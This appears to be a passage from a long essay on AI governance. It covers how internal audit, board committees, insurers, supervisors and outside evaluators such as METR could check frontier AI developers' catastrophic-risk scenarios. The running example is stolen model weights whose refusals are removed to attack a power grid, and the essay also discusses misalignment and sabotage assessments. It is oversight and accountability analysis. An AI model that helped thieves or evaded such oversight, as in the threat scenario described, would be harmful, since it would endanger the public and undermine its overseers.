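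To confirm that the challengers had real access, the auditors check when each of them received the security records and test results. A challenger who got the files the evening before the approval meeting had too little time to review them.

The head of audit reports to the board. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. For example, the board might learn that the theft estimate depends on an untested alarm, who has agreed to test it, and by when. A head of audit who thinks executives are accepting too much risk should raise it with them first and go to the board if that fails. The head of audit can't delay a release, so the team's authority depends on directors acting on its reports.

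### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues, working in a programme run by the London organisation Arcadia Impact, divide audits into three levels. They wrote about catastrophic risk controls in general, but each level covers a different part of a scenario.

| Level | What auditors examine | Cost | How fast findings go out of date | Part of the stolen-weights scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests and safeguards such as filters work as claimed | High | Fast | The chances that thieves can remove the refusals and that the model then gets them into the grid |
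| System | Security, logging, monitoring and incident response | Medium | At a medium pace | The chance of theft |
| Governance | Who decides, with what information, and how objections reach them | Low | Slowly | Whether the approver saw the whole scenario and the objections to it |

An audit of the stolen-weights scenario should include at least some technical checks, such as the alarm test. A company may be tempted to order only the governance audit, because a scenario is a document that somebody approves and because this audit is the cheapest. Gomez and colleagues warn that governance audits can fail to reflect the actual state of a company's systems. Their example is Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited in 2017.

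None of the levels covers the last step in the chain, the 25% chance that the grid operator fails to restore power quickly. The operator is a separate company, so the auditors can only check whether anyone asked the operator or a power grid expert about that figure.

### Who should do it, and how often

Gomez and colleagues prefer to staff internal audit with an in-house head who brings in outside specialists. A fully in-house team keeps sensitive information inside the company and learns how its staff really work, but outsiders may not believe its findings. An outsourced team can start quickly and looks more independent, but it may hope to sell the company consulting services, and it has to see very sensitive material. The choice needn't be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, went from fully outsourced auditors in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024.

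In the stolen-weights scenario, the head of audit could inspect the list of people able to copy the weights, and an outside specialist could check how researchers estimated the time needed to remove the model's refusals, without needing to see the company's defences. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as a model, because METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions. But METR wasn't working for an internal audit team, and a company's answers are weaker evidence than records an auditor pulls from its systems.

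They distinguish how often auditors should revise their plan from how often auditors should examine each area. They recommend that a frontier developer at least write an audit plan each year and update it periodically. Annual audits suit the rules on who writes and approves scenarios, since those rules change slowly. Estimates of what a model can do may need checking every three or six months, but each extra audit takes researchers away from safety work to answer questions they have answered before.

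When something unexpected happens, such as a model turning out to be far better at hacking than its developers predicted, auditors can do a quick review in six to eight weeks that gives weaker assurance. If they start a month before the launch, they will finish after it. Automated auditing is faster and could flag every change to a scenario's figures as it happens, but someone then has to audit the software.

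### What auditors need to see

In an AI company, the auditors' right to unrestricted access could extend to the model weights, which would increase the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors could access into four types and consider what an audit loses without each.

Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who was meant to approve a scenario. It is the least sensitive of the four types, and there seems to be little reason to withhold it. Procedural information covers the methods staff are supposed to use, including how they turn test results into probabilities. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records, and without it auditors can judge whether a process is well designed but not whether anyone follows it. Technical information includes logs, test results and model weights.

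An auditor checking the stolen-weights scenario needs the logs and test results but should rarely need the weights themselves. For the most sensitive records, Gomez and colleagues suggest a clean room, a monitored computing environment from which nobody can export data. In the clean room, an auditor could read the log of who has copied the weights and leave with only a conclusion. A company can also limit how long an auditor has access and how much the auditor can see, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examine the hidden reasoning of two of its models.

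If the company still refuses access, the auditors should give only limited assurance and state which evidence they lacked. Otherwise, a scenario they couldn't check may look to the board much like one that passed.

### The case for internal audit and its limits

The journal *Risk Analysis* published a later version of Schuett's paper in 2024 as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The paper's main argument is that auditors give the board a second source of information about risks. Many directors work part-time and depend on executives to tell them about risks, and a head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play those risks down. In a survey of 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, 86% agreed that developers trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team.

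The survey shows that the idea is popular, but Schuett admits there is little evidence that it works. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to better financial results and less fraud, but they didn't test whether it gives directors a more accurate picture of catastrophic risk. The benefits also depend on whether the auditors are able and willing to find fault.

Qualified auditors will be hard to hire. Schuett doubts that any candidate has all the necessary qualities, and suggests both training experienced auditors in AI and training AI governance specialists in auditing. The company's own safety researchers are the obvious technical recruits, but the self-review rule bars them from auditing their old work for a year. The Institute of Internal Auditors lets a team hire outside experts to fill gaps in its skills, which is another argument for shared staffing.

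Audits are also slow. A sample plan in Gomez and colleagues allots 100 days to auditing a company's tests of cyber capabilities. If those are working days for one person, two auditors would need ten weeks, or nearly two-thirds of the time between releases. Schuett imagines audits of two to four weeks, which would fit a launch schedule better but leave little time to trace every figure in several scenarios. He also argues, sensibly, that auditors shouldn't tie their work to particular model releases. But audits will then often come too late for the current scenario and improve the next one instead, so someone else has to challenge a scenario before the launch.

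The most serious limitation is that a scenario can pass a well-run audit and still be wrong. Auditors are good at catching a figure that changed without explanation, but much worse at catching one that was wrong from the start. If both honest analysts in the grid example wrote down their reasons, answered their challengers and kept their drafts, an auditor would have no grounds for failing either, however far apart their estimates were.

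Internal audit could create a false sense of security. Schuett didn't expect this to be a major issue, because he thought nobody at an AI lab would see audit as a complete solution. But British banks took false comfort from having three lines of defence, which is a reason to worry more than he does.

A company can reduce the danger by giving its auditors a broader objective. Schuett's examples include "find as many flaws as possible", and auditors with that goal will find more than auditors who check whether staff followed the procedure. The auditors could also ask an outside specialist to estimate one step of the chain without seeing the company's figure. If the specialist puts the chance of theft at 10% and the company puts it at 2%, the auditors should report the gap to the board and leave the scenario's owner to explain it. They shouldn't replace the company's figure with their own, because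 they would then own the figure.

### Which developers have it, and what exchanges require

There seems to be no public account of a frontier developer's internal auditors examining its catastrophic scenarios. Seven of the 12 companies that SaferAI reviewed scored zero on internal audit. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that any kind of assurance covered companies' compliance with their safety frameworks.

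Several developers have internal auditors for other purposes. In 2023, Schuett found from company filings that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA appeared to have audit teams, but he found no public sign of one at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so Alphabet's auditors could presumably examine DeepMind's scenarios if the Alphabet board asked them to.

More developers are now subject to stock exchange rules. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November.

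The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function that assesses their risk management and internal controls. A newly listed company has a year to set one up and may outsource it, though not to the firm that audits its accounts. Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA trade, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it, so Anthropic's listing probably doesn't require it to have internal auditors.

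Nasdaq requires an audit committee of independent directors, although newly listed companies get some time to fill it. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because an entity belonging to its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Controlled companies are exempt from some of Nasdaq's governance rules, but they must still have an audit committee.

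US securities law also requires managers of listed companies to report on their controls over financial reporting, normally from the second annual report onwards. The first auditors at a newly listed AI company will therefore probably spend much of their time on its accounts. The New York rule is broad enough to cover catastrophic risk but doesn't mention it. Auditors will probably examine the stolen-weights scenario only if the directors who approve their plan include it.

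## Board committees as owners

The heads of risk and audit both bring their findings to the board, the only body inside the company that can overrule the chief executive. A few tasks in scenario analysis depend on that power. Most boards would give these tasks to a committee, so that a few directors can spend more time on them, and would do well to keep executives off the committee.

### What only a board can do

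In some scenarios, an executive causes the catastrophe. For example, a chief executive might order a copy of the weights for a private purpose and tell the security team to switch off the alarm. A risk officer who reports to that chief executive is unlikely to commission this scenario, but a board can. The risk is plausible enough that Anthropic recommends, for the whole industry, that companies with the most capable models have controls that even their chief executive would struggle to get around. A board can also insist on scenarios that are unwelcome for more ordinary reasons, such as one about the company's main product a month before a launch.

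The board should also decide how much risk is acceptable. If the company promises to act on any scenario with a yearly chance above 0.3%, directors should choose that threshold, because executives with launch dates to meet are badly placed to do it. Directors should write the figure down before anyone has an estimate to compare with it.

The right figure depends on whose losses count. In the earlier invented example, a delay costing $1bn would save the company $0.5bn in expected losses and save everyone else $4.5bn. Directors of an ordinary company, who answer mainly to shareholders, could reasonably turn it down. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which have to weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Let w be the weight a director gives to a dollar lost by outsiders, compared with a dollar lost by the company. In billions of dollars, the delay is worthwhile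 if

0.5 + 4.5w > 1

which is true once w passes about 0.11. A director who cared about strangers' losses only a ninth as much as shareholders' losses would be on the borderline. The law doesn't fix w, so two conscientious directors could vote differently on the same scenario without disagreeing about any of the facts.

The board should also protect the head of risk from being fired by the chief executive, because only someone above the chief executive can block the dismissal. Bank rules already give directors this job.

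Finally, the board has to settle disputes that the lines can't. In the grid example, two honest analysts put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.45% and 0.018%. The board would do better to find out where they disagree than to average their figures, because the average, 0.234%, is below the 0.3% threshold and would give the launch team everything it wanted. The analysts differ by a factor of five on the chance of theft, and by another factor of five on the chance that the grid operator recovers slowly. The board can order a test of the alarm, send someone to talk to the operator, and act on the higher figure until the answers come back.

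### Why directors can't write the scenarios

Vas Narasimhan, an Anthropic director, also runs the drug company Novartis. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, which is good preparation for judging whether the evidence is strong enough to release something dangerous. But he can't spend months questioning engineers to find out who would notice a missing copy of the weights, as Bowman's team did for its sabotage assessment.

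Few directors have the technical knowledge to judge a catastrophic scenario analysis on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than sixty pages on misalignment, which means models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. One claim it defends is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". A director needs help to judge that claim, because nothing in the report would point to a scenario it had missed. Models also change more often than boards meet. In October 2024 Anthropic moved away from having its board approve evaluations in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often.

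Directors also learn about the company mostly from papers that executives prepare. An executive who wants a quiet meeting may be able to leave the stolen-weights scenario unchanged and simply put it in an appendix, with five minutes for questions. OpenAI's board cited a version of this problem when it fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. But directors who don't trust the chief executive's account of the business have little reason to trust a summary of its worst scenarios.

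Even a board with plenty of time and expertise should leave scenario writing to others, because nobody in the company would have the standing to tell directors that a scenario they wrote was wrong.

### Getting better information to directors

A committee can hire its own technical adviser, with a budget that management doesn't control. The adviser could tell directors where the analysts disagree, without redoing the analysis. In the grid example, the analysts agree about the model and disagree about the alarm and the grid operator, so directors would waste an hour by spending it on how thieves remove refusals. Few people are qualified to do this, and many of them have worked for an AI company, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. The committee should at least know which of these ties its adviser has.

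Directors should also hear from people who objected to the scenario, without executives or the objectors' managers in the room. The committee has to choose whom to invite, because management could otherwise send its mildest critic. Holding these sessions on a fixed schedule helps, so that an invitation doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker.

Anthropic's policy gives a board committee some of the information it would need. The board and the trust receive each risk report and the internal feedback on it. At least 200 employees also see the final report without redactions, and a director could ask any of them what is missing.

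Outside reviewers are more useful to a board if directors can speak to them directly, because otherwise management can summarise the criticism as it does the scenario. They are also more useful if their criticism arrives before directors discuss the report. When Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review, the reviewers get the risk report within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment within 30 days, so directors could discuss a report weeks before they see the criticism. Anthropic plans to work towards finishing the outside review first.

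The most direct remedy for management softening scenarios is to give the committee the drafts before management edits them. The writer could send the first complete draft to the committee's secretary on the same day it goes to executives. Each later version would include a list of changes, with who asked for each one and why. Executives could still correct mistakes, but directors would see if, for example, a blackout in the scenario had been shortened from two weeks to two days.

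Showing early drafts to directors has drawbacks. The drafts contain errors, and directors may seize on a frightening figure that an engineer could have quickly corrected. Writers who know that the board is reading may become more guarded. Company lawyers will probably object too, because a dated draft proves that directors knew about a danger. But that is also a fairly good argument for showing them the drafts, since directors who can't later plead ignorance have a stronger reason to act.

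### Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists who held them in early October, shortly before the company went public.

| Who elected them | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
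| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, and one vacancy |

The trust is designed to have five trustees, who Anthropic (2026) says hold no equity in the company. Its appointees became a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined. But Jay Kreps, another appointee, resigned in May, and about five months later the trust still hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders.

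Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. An even split over a severe scenario could therefore have left the decision to Dario Amodei. One empty seat was enough to eliminate the trust's majority, so anyone judging a board's independence should check how many seats are filled as well as how many exist.

According to the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, once the company is public, the trust can generally elect and remove the directors in its seats, who make up a majority of the full board. The founders' 50.1% vote doesn't count in those elections but decides the elections for the other seats. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) adds that one of the trust's seats has additional approval requirements.

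Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and she and her brother are both executives. Chairs usually have a large say in what a board discusses, so a risk head with an unwelcome scenario might have to ask her for time to criticise his plans.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, which according to Sharma helps oversee the safety and security of models. It would be a natural place to send catastrophic scenarios, but the Responsible Scaling Policy's procedures for risk reports mention only the full board and the trust, so it isn't clear whether the committee can commission a scenario or send one back. The AI Office may know more, because Anthropic has signed the EU Code. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must describe in their frameworks how they allocate risk responsibilities, including oversight.

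The trust may not provide much of a check on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its membership supports this view. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had joined a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Stubbs has advised the US government on defence technology, but none of the four is known for studying how AI systems fail.

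The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who can move straight into management could face the same temptation as the HBOS risk directors who wanted promotion. Making trustees wait a year or two before joining management would remove that concern.

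### When Anthropic's board has to approve

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report, and the board and trust hear about it afterwards. Under the policy, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report only if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

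It makes sense to single out this case, because any company can say that its rivals are just as dangerous, and if they all say it, nobody slows down. But the rule also gives management a reason to prefer a milder scenario. Suppose the analysis of the stolen weights puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 220. Executives who still want to go ahead might have to argue that thieves could steal a similar model elsewhere, which would send the report to the board and the trust. If the analysis puts the chance at 1 in 5,600, they can argue that the risk is low in absolute terms, and the same two executives can approve the report themselves. Whether the directors get a vote therefore depends partly on an estimate they haven't yet seen.

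The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. Its rule for redacted risk reports is better. A report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust thinks it is, and that can trigger an outside review. Anthropic could apply the same rule here and let the board or the trust call for a vote.

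The board has more control over the rules than over particular scenarios. Management proposes changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report. It also approves the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. A trustee who suspected that a scenario no longer included insiders could therefore get a second opinion without management's agreement. Anthropic still listed this version of the policy as current on 2 December.

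### Is the board a third line?

In a 2024 essay, Bowman described Anthropic's board, supported by the trust and outside partners, as the third line in the three lines model because directors hadn't helped develop the plans they were judging. Critics found this misleading. Two of the board's four members at the time were executives, one was an investor, and only one was chosen by the trust.

People have continued to argue about the trust online since then. Its defenders see it as a backstop that keeps the company to its mission and doesn't need to be involved in daily management. Sceptics doubt that the board would dismiss an executive over a clear safety lapse, which is when a backstop has to work.

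The changes in membership partly address the criticism, because the trust had chosen half of the sitting directors by October and can choose most of a full board. But even a fully independent board isn't a third line in the Institute of Internal Auditors' model, which assigns that role to internal audit. Directors don't compare drafts or try to copy a dummy file to see whether the alarm goes off. A company that counts its board as the third line may conclude that it doesn't need anyone to do those things.

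### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has more explicit power. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

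That last provision suits scenario analysis well. A model can pass every test while the stolen-weights scenario remains worrying, because the danger comes from an untested alarm and a slow grid operator. A committee that could act only when a model crossed a threshold could not stop the release.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware also wanted the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. The directors in the invented example would then ignore the $1bn cost to shareholders and have little reason to refuse the delay. But people who follow the company's finances at every other meeting may find it hard to set them aside for one item. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks it's hard for them "not to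 be dazzled by the potential for profits."

OpenAI has kept some of its foundation's directors off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Both could read a scenario closely and notice a weak step, and few boards have directors who can.

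The committee's weakness is that it has to step in to stop a release. By default, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, with advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group. The committee can step in only if it learns about the problem in time, so its power depends on who sends it scenarios and when. Aprill points out that OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about its governance, and outsiders can't easily check it.

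The events of 2023 also show that formal authority can be too little to make a board's decision last. The board had the authority to fire Altman and did so, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. A committee that halts a release because of a scenario may face the same reaction, especially if the staff have never seen the scenario and the directors can't explain it without revealing how the weights are protected. Sharing severe scenarios with a few hundred trusted employees beforehand would give the committee some support among the staff.

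### Who can make the company miss a revenue target?

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, suggests that investors ask who can make an AI company miss its revenue target. He imagines a launch that the safety team wants to delay after the company has promised customers delivery and reserved the computing power. His test covers who has the authority to stop a launch, whether the company has the money to wait, and what consequences executives face if they ignore the rules. He wrote it for releases, but it also applies to scenario analysis, which has no authority unless someone at the company is willing to lose money to act on it.

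OpenAI's committee has more authority on paper because it can halt a release, and a severe scenario could be the reason. Anthropic's directors have the general powers of any board, and the trust can replace most of them. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, hadn't seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma wants any override recorded before the release, with the name of the person who decided and the reasons. For a scenario, the executive would sign a statement of which estimate they rejected and why, and the committee would receive it while it could still object.

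He would have the chief financial officer model the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. Anthropic could probably afford one. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8bn with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15bn. He puts its cash at $131bn. Even if the company sold nothing for 90 days, it would use up only about 11% of that cash, and a delayed launch would do far less damage because customers would keep paying for existing models. The harder problem is that Anthropic needs growth to pay for the roughly $800bn it has committed to spend on computing power. Directors should therefore be wary of an executive who says the company can't survive a delay, but they should expect to hear that a delay would badly hurt the share price.

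Consequences are the weakest part of board ownership. Anthropic investigates reports that staff have broken its policy and updates the board on them every quarter, but an executive who softens a scenario by asking for a narrower definition may not have broken any policy. Outside shareholders can't do much to make the trust act. Sharma notes that they can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a defined class of voting power continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the $2 trillion valuation Kahn mentioned before the listing, such a stake could cost as much as $200 billion.

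Recent events have tested companies' financial incentives more than their board committees' authority. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next frontier model so that engineers could improve its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. A month before Amodei's announcement, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own.

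These costly decisions are evidence against the view that AI companies will never give up revenue for safety. But both chief executives supported them. Sharma asks what happens when the chief executive is opposed, and neither company has had to answer that in public since 2023.

A board committee can rehearse a disagreement with the chief executive over a launch before it happens. The committee could take the stolen-weights scenario, at a probability of 1 in 220, have the chief executive argue for launching anyway, and work through who would have to sign what, who could refuse, and how long the money would last. If the directors find that they would have heard about the scenario only after the launch, they can change the reporting process that day.

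## External evaluators, insurers and governments

Directors can overrule a chief executive, but they still hear about the worst scenarios from people who work for the chief executive. Outsiders have less of this problem. They can write a scenario, estimate its damage, or review a version the company wrote. These jobs need different knowledge. A former intelligence officer could write a good scenario about stolen model weights without visiting the company, but would need to see the company's logs to review its version.

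### Insurers as estimators

The US Treasury has described a hypothetical terrorist attack in a particular place and asked insurers to estimate their losses. It did this as part of a yearly data call, compulsory for most insurers since 2017, which helps it see what the government might owe under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the program after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it commits the government to paying part of insurers' losses from a large attack.

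Insurers suit this job because they know which buildings and workers they cover and don't need secret information about terrorists. Under the program, an insurer bears losses up to 20% of the previous year's premiums on the relevant policies, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $2bn in premiums and a $1bn loss would bear the first $400m, and the government would pay $480m of the remaining $600m. The insurer gains little by distorting its estimate, because after a real attack the government's payment would depend on actual losses.

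The exercise produces a cost but not a probability, which is why Carpenter and colleagues added frequency estimates when they adapted it. It also counts only what insurers would pay, which can be a small part of the damage. In *Business Blackout* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies imagined malware that damages 50 generators in the northeastern US and leaves 93 million people without power. They estimated the economic cost at $243bn, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers would pay about $21bn in the first case and $71bn in the second, less than a tenth of the total in both.

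Outside experts could help an AI company with the end of its stolen-weights scenario, where the two honest analysts disagreed about how quickly the grid operator would recover. Insurers and grid engineers probably know more about recovery times than anyone at the company, and they could estimate them without learning how the weights are protected.

An insurer that had sold the company a policy would also lose money by being too optimistic, an incentive few other outsiders have. But its losses stop at the policy's limit. If the limit is $1bn, a $5 trillion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1bn one. Like the shareholders, it therefore has little financial reason to consider damage beyond the most it can lose.

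### Supervisors as scenario writers

Each year the Federal Reserve publishes a severe recession scenario that large US banks must be able to survive. In the 2025 version, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Fed ran this scenario through its own models, using data supplied by 22 banks, and its official estimate was nearly $550bn in losses. European supervisors also write the scenario, but banks make the first estimate with their own models and the supervisors then challenge the results.

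Some evidence suggests that supervisors write harsher scenarios than banks do. In 2009 the Basel Committee reviewed banks' stress tests from before the financial crisis and found that their "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings. That same year, US supervisors wrote a scenario for the 19 largest bank holding companies and projected losses of about $600bn over two years. The banks could expect about $363bn in income to absorb losses over that period, so the projected losses equalled roughly 13 quarters of that income. The comparison favours the supervisors because they were writing in the middle of a crisis. Even then, their harsh scenario was too mild on unemployment, which averaged 9.3% in 2009 rather than the 8.9% they had assumed.

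Banks can still influence their loss estimates when someone else sets the scenario. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) concluded that European banks' changes to their models between the 2014 and 2016 stress tests had reduced their projected losses. But *Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017) found that the projections were informative and unbiased on average. This is decent evidence that a fixed scenario and an attentive supervisor can keep most banks from manipulating their estimates, though a few could cheat without it showing in the average.

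Governments have their own reasons to prefer a mild scenario. In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but in November Ireland had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test included losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the much larger amount they planned to keep, so it effectively assumed that no European government would default. Governments are unlikely to have welcomed a scenario in which one of them did. A government that wants its country's AI companies to stay ahead, or uses their models in its own military, could also be tempted to prefer a mild scenario.

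### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR reviews scenarios and arguments that Anthropic has already written. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought the report didn't show it. The report relied on a staff survey that METR criticised for its sample size and framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected it based on the report alone.

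METR then carried out a much larger investigation into the danger that AI speeds up AI research so much that new capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards for them. Its team, equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

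METR described the access Anthropic gave it as unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included measurements from several stages of training, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

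Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Measure of acceleration | METR's estimate |
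|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80%, a subjective guess |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result.

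A range of 1.1 to 2.9 covers everything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so METR's confidence in a figure near two depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

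METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, so readers would at least know where the gaps were. But METR could not make the company continue. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped, midway through, a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### The August risk report

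The same investigation let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company report has to treat the threshold as met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is a plausible cause.

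In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version that was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but an overall speedup above two still seemed plausible to it. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

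The public sentence would be literally true if the figure were 1.97. But nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a reader could easily have taken the sentence to mean 1.3. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

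This is the best available evidence that a company-written risk report can mislead without a false statement. Anthropic's staff had written down the important caveat, but it didn't reach the public. Secrecy is a weak explanation, because "roughly two" would have helped competitors hardly more than "not yet by a factor of 2". Still, METR's findings don't establish why the wording changed, and METR agreed with the report's conclusion about catastrophic risk, as it had in May.

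Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, also defends the reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of them, because Anthropic has disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to. He adds the condition that it isn't silently leaving out the worst. Only someone who has seen the private version can check this.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic accepted most of METR's findings. Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa identifies him as the Responsible Scaling Officer, but he had given up that post in 2024. McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up.

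On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have prompted the change, but Cotra notes that Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

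Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. A week later, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

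The company's worry about competitors is reasonable, and the same worry is a reason to leave details of the alarm out of a published stolen-weights scenario. But it is a much better reason not to publish the evidence than not to show it to a few legislators in a closed room. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to use a subpoena, which would at least mean that the company isn't the only one deciding who can be trusted.

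### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Anthropic chose its own evaluator, METR. The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own inspectors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers and the regulator took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

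- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks.
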